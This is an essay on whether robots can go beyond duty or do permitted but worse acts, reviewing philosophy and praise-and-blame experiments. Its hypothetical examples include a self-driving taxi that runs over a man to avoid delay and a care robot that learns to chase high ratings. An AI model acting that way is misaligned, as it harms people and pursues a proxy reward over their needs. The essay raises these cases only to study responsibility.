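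Archer argues, against Heyd, that a supererogatory act need not have an altruistic intention. In one counterexample, which he takes from Gregory Mellema, terrorists order a political prisoner to renounce his government. The prisoner refuses on principle and faces torture, though his refusal will benefit nobody and nobody will hear of it. Archer's own example is Simon Wiesenthal, the Holocaust survivor who spent his life tracking down fugitive Nazis. Even if Wiesenthal aimed only at justice, and not at anyone's benefit, his work still seems to go beyond duty.

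Archer therefore proposes a weaker condition. The agent must intend the act under a description that captures what makes it meritorious, but need not think of it in moral terms. For example, a moral nihilist named Hugo runs into a burning building to save the people inside. His rescue meets this condition because he intends to save them.

A robot might qualify in the way Hugo does. Suppose the subway robot's planning software has the goal of getting the stranger off the track and selects the jump to achieve it. If this amounts to an intention, the robot meets the main part of Archer's condition without having any moral beliefs. It would not meet that part if it had merely tripped and knocked the stranger clear.

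A sceptic can deny that a stored goal is an intention. Bringsjord's theorem prover derives a formula meaning that the Nao intends to dive, but a designer can put an intention operator into a program without giving the robot a mind. This objection may also imply that robots can't do their duty. Archer describes a taxpayer who does her duty by paying *intentionally*, whatever her motive. If doing one's duty also takes an intention, a robot without intentions can't do its duty by telling the resident about lunch, let alone exceed it. The sceptic would have to explain why only supererogation requires an intention.

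Archer's definition of merit gives the sceptic a better argument. He calls an act meritorious if the agent intends it under a description on which it would be praiseworthy *if done for the right reasons*. Hugo could have acted for the right reasons, and perhaps did. If no robot can act for such reasons, it is unclear whether the definition applies to robots. Even then, the robot's visit could be beyond the call in DWE's sense, which doesn't depend on intentions.

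Bringsjord takes an intermediate position, appealing to subjective experience to rank an imaginary robot's rescue below a person's. One way to explain this ranking is that a person who goes ahead despite being terrified does something that a machine calculating its chances does not. This would explain a difference in credit, but not why the robot's rescue is optional in the first place, and the argument from cost is that it isn't optional.

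A robot without interests does seem incapable of one kind of supererogation. Archer considers an agent with two options, one worth 10 to the agent and 1 to someone else, and the other worth 1 to the agent and 10 to the other person. The total is 11 either way, but choosing the second can be supererogatory because the agent gives up some of their own benefit. Both options are worth 0 to the robot itself, so the totals become 1 and 10, and choosing the second is just choosing the better option.

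### Human heroes as models

Some researchers nevertheless want robots to learn from human heroes. Wiltshire (2015), in *A Prospective Framework for the Design of Ideal Artificial Moral Agents*, proposes the heroic robot as the ideal designers should aim for. He starts from a theory that heroism comes from the interaction between character strengths, such as bravery and integrity, and situations that give people an opportunity to act morally. He then proposes a connectionist model of robotic heroism, built from a network of simple connected units. Since there are few accounts of real robots behaving morally, he takes his examples from film and fiction.

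Scheutz and Arnold think that discussing a robot's virtues is the wrong approach. They want designers to ask which action is best and set aside what kind of agent performs it. Bravery illustrates the problem, since it is hard to be brave with nothing to fear. Wiltshire could reply that a robot only needs to *act* as a brave person would. But a brave person's judgment about when to take a risk suits someone risking her own life. A robot that copied it might stay out of a fire that could only scorch its casing, or risk itself too readily when its user depends on it.

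Pengelly has a different complaint, that machine ethics suffers from a "deontic bias", a narrow focus on the concerns of social morality. He thinks this bias weakens the case that machines could be moral subjects, leads researchers to overlook promising questions, and gives other disciplines an oversimplified picture of moral theory. His example of what the field neglects is supererogation. The charge is fair to rulebooks and logics that contain only obligation, permission and prohibition, but less fair to Bringsjord and Wiltshire, who both made going beyond duty central to their proposals.

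Pengelly's second criticism, which does apply to them, is that adding a human category to a machine isn't enough if the human reason for having the category is missing. He concludes that machine supererogation, if it is possible at all, would need a very different justification. The book *The Possibilities of Machine Morality* (Anthem Press) makes the more general claim that some familiar moral structures would have no equivalent for machines, and that machines could engage with moral concepts in ways people can't.

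The justification Pengelly has in mind could rest on what the resident can demand or on what the home leaves to the robot's discretion. Both depend on the robot's relations with people, not on how much it can bear. They work best for small favours. It is much harder to use either to justify letting the road-repair robot stand by while a car hits a child.

### Permission to do the worse thing

Suberogation raises a similar question, as the example of the robot in the last seat on the minibus showed. What could make it permissible for a machine with no comforts of its own to do the worse thing?

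The argument from cost would rule out suberogation for robots as well as supererogation. A robot whose prerogatives are all 0 does wrong whenever it chooses an option that it has less reason to choose. For example, if it has time to reassure an anxious resident but answers her curtly, its answer is forbidden, not merely bad.

Benn's example of the ticket suggests another answer. She believes that putting the ticket in the bin would be suberogatory, although it spares Olivia nothing. In her view, an act that is worse than another and spares the agent nothing more might be bad without being forbidden. Olivia must then be permitted to bin the ticket for some reason other than her own interests, plausibly because Mary has no claim to it. Mary would have no more claim if a robot had found it. A robot that threw the ticket away in front of her would be doing something bad but permitted, and so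 would the robot that answers curtly, provided that the resident can demand the information but not the warmth.

This answer is weaker for robots than for people. We usually tolerate small unkindnesses from people, partly because policing their manners would be intrusive. Reprogramming a robot to be polite doesn't intrude on it, so the home has little reason to tolerate the curt reply once it knows about it. That gives the home a good reason to change the robot's rules, but it doesn't prove that the robot has broken them.

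A robot can also rely on someone else's permission to do the worse thing. Suppose the train passenger sends her robot ahead to hold the window seat, and the couple arrive to find it sitting there. If she had the right to take the seat, she presumably had the right to send the robot. The robot does nothing forbidden by staying there, but if anyone ought to feel a little ashamed, it is the passenger.

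## How people praise and blame robots in experiments

Psychologists can test whether people treat robots as if they could go beyond their duty, even if no robot can. If people praise a robot for a good act but wouldn't blame it for doing less, their judgments match the classical analysis of supererogation, and they may see the act as more than the robot had to do. This evidence is stronger the more closely ordinary praise and blame follow duty. Researchers have tested that link more directly with humans than with robots.

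### Praise for people who exceed their duties

*Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required* (Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro, 2024) reports six studies on what earns praise and what people conclude from hearing it. In the first, 150 Americans each named and rated one act that they considered a duty and one that went beyond duty. The last column of the table gives the size of each difference as Cohen's *d*. Psychologists conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

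| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Duty | Beyond duty | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise deserved for doing it | 3.84 | 5.53 | 0.76 |
| Blame deserved for not doing it | 4.81 | 3.26 | 0.60 |
| Whether people should do it | 6.35 | 5.26 | 0.68 |
| How likely the participant would be to do it | 6.52 | 5.11 | 0.73 |

The first two rows fit the classical analysis only roughly. A rating of 1 meant no praise or no blame, so participants on average gave some praise for doing a duty and some blame for not going beyond it. The blame does not fit well with the condition that nobody is blameworthy for omitting a supererogatory act. It fits better with Archer's view that such omissions can be blameworthy, although some participants may have listed acts they partly regarded as duties.

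Anderson and colleagues treat the third row as a measure of obligation. But participants rated acts beyond duty 5.26 out of 7 on whether people should do them, even though they had chosen these acts because no duty required them. McNamara would predict this, since in his logic people ought to do the best thing they are permitted to do, but they don't have to do it.

Participants also usually pictured a duty to someone in particular as owed to a close relative or someone similarly close (87%), whereas they pictured acts beyond duty as mostly for strangers (68%). What counts as a duty also depends on a person's job. Anderson and colleagues point out that saving a life is normally part of a physician's duty, but an engineer who did it would more likely be going beyond hers. A robot has no relatives, so an experimenter who wants to know what people think it owes anyone should specify its job.

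In the second study, 100 people predicted what someone in an unfamiliar situation would do after others praised or condemned that person's behaviour. They expected praise to make the person repeat the behaviour (6.34 out of 7) and condemnation to make the person stop (1.93).

The other four studies tested the reverse inference. If people mostly praise what goes beyond duty, hearing an act praised should make it seem less required. In the third study, 1,146 people imagined visiting a foreign country where they or somebody else helped an elderly man with his bags. A bystander praised the helper, merely remarked on the help or said nothing. When somebody else was the helper, participants who read the praise estimated that 51% of local people would help, while those who read no comment estimated 62%. Those who read the praise also rated helping as less required, at 3.27 out of 7 compared with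 3.74. A mere remark barely changed the estimate of how many would help, at 60%. But when participants imagined helping the man themselves, a remark lowered this estimate as much as praise did.

The effect was much larger for tipping. In the fifth study, 580 people imagined tipping a taxi driver 15% in a country they didn't know, and in the sixth, 300 people imagined doing the same in a restaurant. In both scenarios, a friend's wife then praised the tip, criticised it or did neither.

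| Average answer | After praise | After criticism | After neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local people who tip taxi drivers at least 15% | 26% | 46% | 51% |
| How required people there feel to tip (1 to 7) | 3.04 | 5.05 | 4.42 |
| How acceptable it would be to tip less next time (1 to 7) | 5.28 | 3.10 | 3.81 |
| Local people who tip at least 15% in restaurants | 27% | 40% | 60% |
| How far people there expect others to tip in restaurants (1 to 7) | 3.04 | 4.52 | 4.51 |

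The wife's reaction accounted for 14% to 22% of the variation in answers in the taxi study, while the bystander's reaction in the third study accounted for only 2% to 4%. One reason may be that tipping is a convention, and a foreigner has little to judge by except what local people say. The wife also guessed that the driver was "quite happy", which may have suggested that he hadn't expected a tip. The taxi study is therefore better evidence about how people learn customs than about how they identify moral duties.

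Praise also made participants predict that they would tip slightly less next time, contrary to the general belief that the second study recorded. The fourth study found no such effect. Its 440 participants read about a player in an economic game who received $10 and gave $4 of it to a stranger. If an observer praised the gift, participants thought that recipients expected less ($3.58 on average, compared with $4.33 after a neutral message), but they predicted almost the same gift in the next round ($4.00, compared with $3.97).

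None of the six studies involved a robot. If people reason about machines the same way, a new nurse who hears a colleague praise the care-home robot for visiting a resident may conclude that visits aren't part of the robot's job.

### A robot that attacks an intruder

In *The Double Standard of Ownership*, Washington and Friedman (2025) asked people to praise and blame robots. They ran three experiments with 746 Americans to find out how people divide responsibility between an owner and property that can act on its own.

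In the first experiment, 165 participants read about Kenny, who was in a park with Ari. Ari wandered off and met a boy whose teddy bear had fallen into a pond. In one version, Ari returned the bear, and participants judged whether Kenny or Ari deserved more praise. In the other, Ari ran away with it, and they judged who deserved more blame. Each participant answered for several kinds of Ari, including a pet, a robot, a child and an employee. When Ari was a robot, blame ratings were 1.47 points closer to Kenny's end of a seven-point scale than praise ratings were. When Ari was an employee, the two ratings did not differ significantly.

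The 179 participants in the second experiment rated the two characters separately, because a single scale can't show whether both deserve a lot of praise or neither deserves any. This time the robot Ari attacked a man who had entered the fenced backyard of a character called Jim. The man was either a criminal or an elderly neighbour with dementia. Participants gave the robot 2.17 points more praise for attacking the criminal than blame for attacking the neighbour. They blamed its owner 0.98 points more than the robot, but praised him 0.69 points less.

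The robot got more praise than blame, but so did a pet (by 3.47 points), a child (2.83) and an employee (1.79). People may also have blamed the robot little because they excused it for a mistake, since a machine that attacks an intruder might not know that he is a confused neighbour.

Surprise might have inflated the praise, because people don't expect a dog or a robot to be heroic. Washington and Friedman examined this only for dogs, in their third experiment, which had 402 participants. Participants praised a dog and its owner about equally for their own good acts, but blamed the owner at least two points more for his own bad ones. The gap for dogs therefore seems to come from a reluctance to blame them. The same may be true of robots, but a robot's heroism could be more surprising than a dog's.

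None of this shows that participants thought the robot had gone beyond its duty. They were not told whether it was there to guard the house or mow the lawn. They knew the duty of only one of the four attackers, the employee, a security guard whose job was to deal with intruders. He too received more praise than blame, and more praise than his employer. People can therefore give someone a high rating for praise even when he was doing his duty, as Urmson's doctor was when he stayed with his plague patients.

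Duty may explain the ratings of owners better than those of robots. Washington and Friedman suggest that people think owners have to stop their property from causing harm, but don't think they have to make it do good. An owner whose robot attacks a neighbour may then seem negligent, whereas one whose robot stops a criminal has done nothing special. This explanation is incomplete, because it seems to imply that owners should get more blame for harm than praise for good, and they didn't in the second and third experiments.

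The balance between praise and blame can also depend on how a story describes the robot. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025) reports seven experiments in which participants read short stories about a robot or a human whose action had good or bad consequences. At first the stories used "mentalistic" language, which attributes mental states to the agent. Participants then held the robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, but judged its action equally intentional in both cases. With a human agent, they gave higher ratings of both responsibility and intentionality when the consequences were bad.

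The researchers then removed the language about mental states and clarified the question about responsibility, and the pattern reversed. Participants gave both robots and humans more praise, and rated their actions as more intentional, when the consequences were good. The researchers suggest that readers choose a charitable explanation when a story doesn't mention a guilty state of mind. The clearer question may also have contributed, because the researchers made both changes at once. Either way, a gap between praise and blame may come from the way a story is written, so it is weak evidence of what people think a robot has to do.

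### Blame for doing nothing

Experiments on robots that fail to act are older and more numerous. If people in these experiments blame a robot for not doing something, they presumably don't regard the act as supererogatory. If they also believe that whatever is blameworthy is forbidden, they must think the robot was required to act.

Blame for an omission suggests that people see a duty to act, but it doesn't prove that they do. Participants in the first study by Anderson and colleagues gave some blame for omitting acts beyond duty. Defenders of suberogation also hold that people can deserve blame without violating a duty.

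The classic experiments use a version of the trolley problem. In a coal mine, a repairman or a repair robot sees a runaway train that will kill the four miners on board. Switching the train to a side track would save them but kill a miner working there. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) found in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* that people generally thought the repairman was permitted to switch the train, yet blamed him more for switching it than for doing nothing. They blamed the robot almost as much for doing nothing as for switching the train. One reading is that people think a robot has a stronger duty than a human to save the larger number.

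Three further experiments in Malle and Scheutz, *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), gave mixed support. In the first, with 633 people, participants blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for doing nothing than for switching the train, but blamed a human much more for switching it. They blamed a human-looking robot in the same pattern as the human. The difference between the mechanical robot and the human disappeared when the story emphasised the single miner. The second experiment, with 941 people, did not reproduce the difference even with neutral wording, and participants blamed every kind of agent more for acting. In the third, with 423 people, the difference reappeared, though the result for the illustrated mechanical robot fell just short of statistical significance.

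Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, then tested people in Japan, where an earlier study by Komatsu hadn't found the pattern. The table shows average blame in their two experiments and in the two 2016 experiments that supported the finding. Participants rated blame on a slider from no blame to the most blame possible.

| Experiment | Robot acts | Robot does nothing | Human acts | Human does nothing |
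|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, first (mechanical robot, neutral wording) | 24.0 | 31.4 | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third (mechanical robot, with pictures) | 33.6 | 38.7 | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, first (Japan) | 36.3 | 30.4 | 38.3 | 22.0 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, second (Japan and US) | 42.4 | 23.7 | 41.2 | 14.3 |

In every row, an inactive robot gets more blame than an inactive human. But in the two later experiments, participants blamed the robot more for acting than for doing nothing, so the original result holds only as a comparison with humans. The difference between the inactive robot and the inactive human is also fairly small. In the last experiment, it was significant across both countries, but not among the American participants alone.

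Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, didn't reproduce even that comparison in its original form. Their 195 students read about a railway worker or an AI program that could redirect a trolley to save five people. They blamed the AI more than the worker, by 44 points to 32 on a 100-point scale, but whether the agent had acted made no significant difference. Another 194 students read a version in which the only way to save the five was to push someone off a footbridge, and they blamed both human and AI agents more for acting than for not acting. These results suggest that people may simply dislike having an AI make life-and-death decisions.

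### Blame without a difference in duty

Participants in several of these experiments also answered a question about norms before they learned what the agent did. Komatsu and colleagues asked whether intervening was morally permissible. In their second experiment, where the agent could stop the train by opening a chute and sending one miner to his death, 54.8% of Americans said this was permissible for the robot and 56.8% for the human. In Japan the figures were 50.6% and 39.7%. The Japanese participants therefore had a looser standard for the robot than for the human, but the Americans did not.

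The researchers then looked at participants who had called the intervention permissible and who then learned that the agent hadn't intervened. In both countries, these participants blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human. Komatsu and colleagues assume that these participants saw inaction as violating a norm. But that doesn't follow from their answer, because someone can think a robot is allowed to open the chute without thinking it is required to.

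Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, in *AI in the Sky*, came closer to asking about duty. In their scenario, a military pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI has permission to launch a missile at terrorists preparing a suicide attack, but a child has entered the blast zone. Participants said what the agent *should* do before learning what it did. About 83% said the AI should launch the strike, compared with 80% for the drone and 83% for the human.

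Although people wanted all three agents to do the same thing, they blamed them differently. In the second of the three studies, after adjustment for overall differences in blame, the human received 9.6 points more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, while the AI received 9.6 points less. This is the opposite of the trolley result, since here people blamed the human more for holding back. Malle and his co-authors suggest that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, which excuses him more for launching the strike than for cancelling it. In line with this, the extra blame for cancelling shrank from over 20 points to 8.5 when the commanders gave the pilot full authority to decide, although this difference wasn't quite significant.

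People can agree about what an agent should do and still blame it more or less, depending on what excuses they think it has. Nor does "should" always imply a duty. In the first study by Anderson and colleagues, participants said that people should do many things that they had just described as beyond duty.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that participants blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who followed it, and that this difference was similar for humans and machines. This supports using blame to detect a broken norm when the experimenter has said what the norm is. It is harder to infer an unstated norm from the amount of blame.

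Low blame is also hard to interpret because some people won't blame a machine at all, either because they think it has no moral capacities or because they hold its programmers responsible. In the three experiments by Malle and Scheutz, between 23% and 36% of participants explicitly rejected artificial agents as targets of blame, but only 12% to 17% rejected them as targets of judgments about wrongness. In the first drone study, 29% denied that the AI was a moral agent and 51% denied that the drone was. If a participant gives a robot no blame for skipping a visit to a resident, it could mean that they think the visit was optional or that they think robots are never to blame. If a machine is never blamed, the classical analysis would count every praiseworthy act it could perform as supererogatory, however little effort the act took.

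Many people hold robots responsible. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports that participants in the United States, Japan and Germany judged an action about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or a robot. They rated the robot much less morally responsible than the human, but its average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale. Experimenters therefore can't assume that every low rating for a robot is a refusal to blame machines, and have to ask participants for their reasons.

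### Separating required from optional good acts

A trolley problem is a poor test of supererogation because saving the four miners means killing someone else. A supererogatory act has to be permitted, and people who object to the intervention may think it is forbidden. Rescues that don't require killing anyone are better tests. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments in which 3,752 people compared robots' and humans' decisions about whom to save after an accident. Participants judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. The rescuer had to save somebody, so the experiments don't show whether participants thought a robot could permissibly have saved nobody.

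None of these experiments compares how people judge a robot's good act when it is required and when it is optional. Researchers could test this simply with the care-home robot by telling half the participants that the home requires it to visit residents whenever lunch moves, and the other half that it may text, phone or visit. The robot would then either visit the resident or send a text. Participants would say whether it had to visit, and how much praise it deserves for visiting or blame for only texting. A second group could judge a human care assistant in the same situations.

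Participants' praise would be better evidence of what they think goes beyond the robot's duty if they praised it less for a required visit than for an optional one, as Anderson and colleagues found with human duties. Equal praise for both visits would make it weak evidence. The researchers could also test whether people infer duties from praise by having a nurse praise the robot and asking participants whether visits are part of its job.

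Letting people meet the robot would be better still. Participants in the experiments described here mostly read stories and had to imagine the robot, and they didn't all imagine the same one. When Komatsu and colleagues showed participants six pictures and asked which was closest to the robot they had imagined, Japanese participants chose machine-like robots more often than Americans did. Malle and Scheutz, whose experiments are now ten years old, had already found that a picture might change how people allocate blame. They expected responses to robots to change as the technology and its portrayal in the media changed.

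## Whether robots should be praised or blamed

Whether a robot deserves praise or blame is a separate question from what people achieve by praising or blaming it. A nurse who tells the care-home robot "That was kind of you" after a visit may be wrong about its kindness and still make further visits more likely. Many participants in these experiments blamed robots, but that doesn't show that the robots deserved it or that blaming them would do any good.

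### What a robot can deserve

The most demanding idea of desert is *basic desert*. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, reports the philosopher Derk Pereboom's view that people who are responsible in this sense deserve praise or blame just because they did the act while understanding its moral status, not because praising or blaming them would have good effects. Gogoshin assumes that AI systems can't be responsible in this way. The care-home robot may visit a resident without understanding why visiting is good. If it can't care about her, it doesn't visit out of concern, and it would be odd to reproach it for lacking concern if it stayed away.

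*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) explains why many philosophers find it absurd to blame a robot. On some theories, blaming someone means judging that they have shown ill will. On others, it means feeling resentment or indignation, or trying to make them feel sorry. A robot seems to be an unsuitable target for any of these responses. *Robots to Blame?* argues that blaming robots fails to meet the rational constraints on blame and is also morally wrong in itself.

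These doubts extend to praise, because being praiseworthy for an act is one way of being responsible for it (Telech, *Praise*, 2022). Praise may even be harder to deserve than blame. *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2023), a summary of a paper about people who use AI to write, explains that on traditional theories carelessness can be enough for blame, but credit requires effort, talent or sacrifice. A robot that never tires and has nothing to lose makes no effort or sacrifice, and any talent it has arguably belongs to its makers.

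*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte 2024) defends a less demanding kind of desert, called *attributability*. An agent is blameworthy in this sense if its conduct shows something bad about it. If Babila steps on your foot to hurt you, this shows that she is cruel, whereas if Abegail does it because somebody pushed her, it shows nothing about her. Judging Babila cruel and disapproving of what she did is a form of blame, but it need not involve resentment or imply that she deserves punishment. McNamara's ranking of how well acts reflect on a person measures something similar.

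In their main example, Altehenger and her co-authors compare two taxi drivers. Travis, a human, cares only about profit. Driving down a dark, narrow lane, he sees a man lying in the road. Stopping would cause a delay and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi, has the same goal, registers the same facts and does the same thing. Travis's act shows that he is indifferent to morality, and they argue that Tesber's act shows the same indifference.

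Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber can be indifferent as Travis is, against the obvious objection that it can't care about anything. They use a theory from the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, on which caring about something means desiring it for its own sake. On this theory, an agent desires something for its own sake if representing that thing makes its learning system more likely to release a positive signal, which strengthens whatever led to the result. Many AI systems learn this way. If Tesber's learning system responds like this to higher profits, then Tesber desires profit in the same sense that Travis does. It has no such desire for what is right or good, which explains why it didn't stop.

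A critic could still object that Tesber never had the capacity to care about the man. But the same may be true of psychopaths, and Altehenger and colleagues point out that several prominent theorists consider them blameworthy in the attributability sense. Anyone who excuses Tesber for this reason should be prepared to excuse psychopaths too.

Under the theory, an agent is also praiseworthy for an act that expresses good will. But good will presumably requires a desire for the good, while lacking that desire can be enough for blame. Suppose the care-home robot learned to visit residents because they give visits high ratings. It may then desire high ratings and not care whether anyone understands that lunch has moved.

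On some other theories of praise, robots might be praiseworthy. One view is that an agent is praiseworthy if the reasons that explain why it acted are also the reasons that make the act right. *In praise of animals* argues that some animals are praiseworthy on this view. A robot might be too, if it visits a resident because she tends to misread texts. The paper acknowledges that its conclusion about animals could count against the view, and anyone who finds praise for robots absurd can raise the same objection. Eisenbach (2026) holds that a praiseworthy response manifests a sufficient degree of moral sensitivity. A robot that visits the residents who are anxious or hard of hearing seems more sensitive than one that visits everybody on a timer, though a sceptic will deny that either is sensitive to anything moral.

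At most, these arguments show that some robots' conduct is callous or considerate in more than a figurative sense, and the case for "callous" is stronger. They don't show that a robot can deserve a reward or a punishment.

### Understanding before blame

Pengelly argues that people don't understand machine agency well enough to judge how culpable a machine is or to blame it effectively. He therefore suggests a conception of responsibility that puts understanding before blame and suits both humans and machines.

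If the care-home robot gives an anxious resident a curt answer, the staff would, on Pengelly's approach, first try to find out why. The robot may have failed to notice her anxiety, noticed it but given it no weight, or been following an instruction to finish its round by noon. Each of these causes needs a different repair. Good behaviour needs the same investigation. If the robot visits a resident only because its charging point is in her corridor, the visits may stop when somebody moves the charger, however often the staff have praised them.

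This is good advice about what to do first, but understanding can also support blame. Nobody could reasonably call Tesber callous without knowing why it kept driving, and knowing why makes the word seem more apt. Pengelly's argument also depends on how little people now understand machines, so it would weaken if people could reliably identify a machine's reasons. And an explanation of Tesber's priorities may not be enough for the dead man's family, who may also want people to say that what it did was unacceptable.

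### What praise and blame can achieve

Blame can do some good even if its target doesn't deserve it. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) examine which of blame's main purposes it could still serve when the target is a machine. They don't discuss praise, so the last column of the table extends their list to the care-home robot.

| Purpose of blame | Can it work with a machine? | Counterpart for praise |
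|---|---|---|
| Making the wrongdoer suffer | Probably not | Giving the robot pleasure, which probably fails too |
| Changing behaviour | Yes, if the machine can learn from it | Encouraging more visits |
| Starting a conversation about what happened | Yes, at least among people | Staff discuss how best to give residents news |
| Protesting | Yes | None that is obvious |
| Showing what one values | Yes | Residents see that staff value visits |
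| Adjusting a relationship | Yes | Trusting the robot with more tasks |

Several of these purposes depend mainly on the people who hear the blame. In one of Altehenger and Menges's examples, a robot waiter serves white customers before others. A diner who objects shows solidarity with the customers who had to wait, whether or not the robot understands her. People also condemn slaveholders who died long ago, and this can help the living think about how to act.

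Adjusting a relationship can be purely practical. Altehenger and Menges imagine an AI butler that begins to put searching for bargains ahead of planning the staff's work, and the staff end up quarrelling. Its users then stop relying on it, much as an employer would give a careless butler's duties to somebody else.

Undeserved blame is normally unfair because it hurts the person who receives it. Blame probably doesn't hurt today's machines, so Altehenger and Menges think this objection doesn't apply to blaming them. If they are right, people can sometimes have good reason to blame a robot without first deciding whether it deserves blame.

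They are also optimistic about changing a machine's behaviour. A human supervisor could reprogram it in response to complaints, or it could learn from them directly. Unlike a person, it would not relapse through weakness of will, and a well-programmed machine would not respond by blaming somebody else.

But a robot can learn the wrong lesson from praise and blame. Suppose a nurse praises the care-home robot for visits and criticises it for texts, and the robot converts both into a single reward. It will learn to visit, but not that texting was permitted. If she also criticises it for telling nobody, it may treat a text as a milder version of the same failure. To teach the robot the difference, her feedback would have to separate "you didn't do your job" from "you could have done it better". Some residents also praise more freely than others, so a robot that learned from praise alone might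 visit those residents and text the rest.

### Who loses the credit or the blame

Blaming a robot may let the people behind it off too easily. Wasserziehr argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that the more people humanise AI systems, the easier it is for the systems' creators to dodge responsibility. Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021), in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, consider whether victims might use robots as scapegoats when they can't hold any human accountable. The 513 participants in Stuart and Kneer's experiment were less willing to blame a robot for taking a risk when harm resulted than when it didn't, perhaps because they didn't want to excuse the humans responsible.

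Altehenger and Menges accept that this danger is real and can outweigh the reasons for blaming a machine. But sometimes no human is at fault, so blaming the machine excuses nobody. In other cases a victim needs support immediately, and the designer isn't there to blame.

Writers disagree about how often nobody is responsible for what an AI does. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that large numbers of AI agents could produce a great deal of activity for which no entity is responsible. A care home can reduce the problem by naming someone to answer for its robot, so that residents can call the robot rude and still know whom to complain to.

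Robots can also get credit for people's work. According to AIhub, people prevent most failures of automated systems by correcting them, but the systems get the credit for being reliable. Suppose an assistant quietly checks every message that the care-home robot delivers. Her manager may praise the robot for its perfect record and then blame her for the one mistake she misses. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation also creates "achievement gaps" by leaving people with fewer achievements of their own, which can make their work less meaningful.

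Robots could also create a gap in credit for acts that go beyond duty. An assistant who walks to a resident's room at the end of a long shift may deserve praise. If she presses a button to send a robot instead, she makes almost no effort and deserves less. If the robot deserves none, the resident gets a visit that duty did not require, but nobody earns much praise for it. Yet if the assistant carelessly sends the robot to the wrong room, she is as blameworthy as she would have been without the robot.

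The gap need not be complete. In experiments by Earp, Porsdam Mann, Liu and colleagues, participants generally gave people more credit for beneficial text produced with a personalised language model than with a standard one. People who made the robot's act possible may also deserve some credit. For example, a manager may be going beyond her own duty if she pays for a second robot to give residents visits that their contracts don't promise.

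### A medal for a robot

Praising a machine as a hero has further risks. In *Does K-2SO Deserve a Medal?* (K-2SO is a robot in the *Star Wars* film *Rogue One*), Maurer imagines an infantry squad with a robot named Joe. Joe carries weapons and medical supplies, stands guard and tells dirty jokes. It can't disobey its programming, desert or pretend to be ill, and it feels no pain, fear or pride. Maurer, a lawyer with combat experience, asks whether soldiers would honour Joe, reward it or risk their lives for it, but deliberately leaves the questions open.

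Joe has a weak claim to a medal for courage. Maurer cites Aristotle's view that people become brave by training themselves to endure terrors, and Joe has none to endure. Maurer also quotes the journalist Sebastian Junger, who describes heroism as "a negation of the self", but Joe's programming doesn't allow it to put itself first.

A ceremony could still help the soldiers mark what they went through and what they value in one another. But if Joe received the same medal as a frightened soldier who stayed at her post, she might conclude that the army cared only about the result. A commendation for the whole squad, including the technicians who maintain Joe, would avoid this.

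It would be more dangerous if soldiers risked their lives to recover Joe. Maurer observes that military training stresses loyalty and selfless effort for the group, not the human qualities of the person beside you. A soldier who promises never to leave a fallen comrade might apply the promise to Joe, and might find it even harder to leave Joe behind if the army has called it a hero. Yet unless Joe has interests of its own or people's safety depends on recovering it, the army loses only equipment by abandoning it. Maurer also wonders whether soldiers will come to seek robots' opinions. If Joe holds its position under fire, this shows it is reliable at that task, but not that anyone should defer to it about whether to attack a village.

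### What a robot's own norms need

If robots never deserve praise or blame, none of their acts can be supererogatory or suberogatory on McNamara's revised definitions. If a designer removes the conditions about praise and blame, supererogation is reduced to "beyond the call" and suberogation to "permissibly suboptimal". These two notions describe only the act and its alternatives, so a robot can use them whether or not it deserves praise or blame.

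McNamara argued that an agent deciding what to do normally needs only these notions, so the robot loses little by doing without praise. A robot that sought credit might do worse, because it would have a reason to prefer the good acts that people notice.

Doing without blame loses more than doing without praise. A phone call and a needlessly curt answer are then both classed only as permissibly suboptimal, although only the curt answer is bad. Driver's original definition of suberogation, which doesn't mention blame, suggests that a designer could mark permitted acts that fall short of what a resident may fairly expect. The robot could then apologise for a curt answer, or alert the staff if it gave too many, without apologising for every phone call.

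A robot's norms for its own conduct therefore seem to need a third act-based notion, "bad but permitted". These norms would not need praise or blame, even if Altehenger and colleagues are right about attributability. If they are right, people could judge the robot considerate or callous, but the robot could choose what to do without judging itself in that way.

A robot needs to know something about praise and blame to understand people. When a nurse says "You didn't have to do that", the robot should be able to recognise the remark as thanks. If a care assistant stays after her shift to sit with a dying resident, the robot shouldn't treat her leaving on time the next day as a lapse. It can represent how people make such judgments without making them itself.

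Software that rated the staff would still need the full notions of supererogation and suberogation, and all the information about people that these notions require. A home that can't supply this information could have the software record what the staff did, and leave praise and blame to someone who knows the staff.
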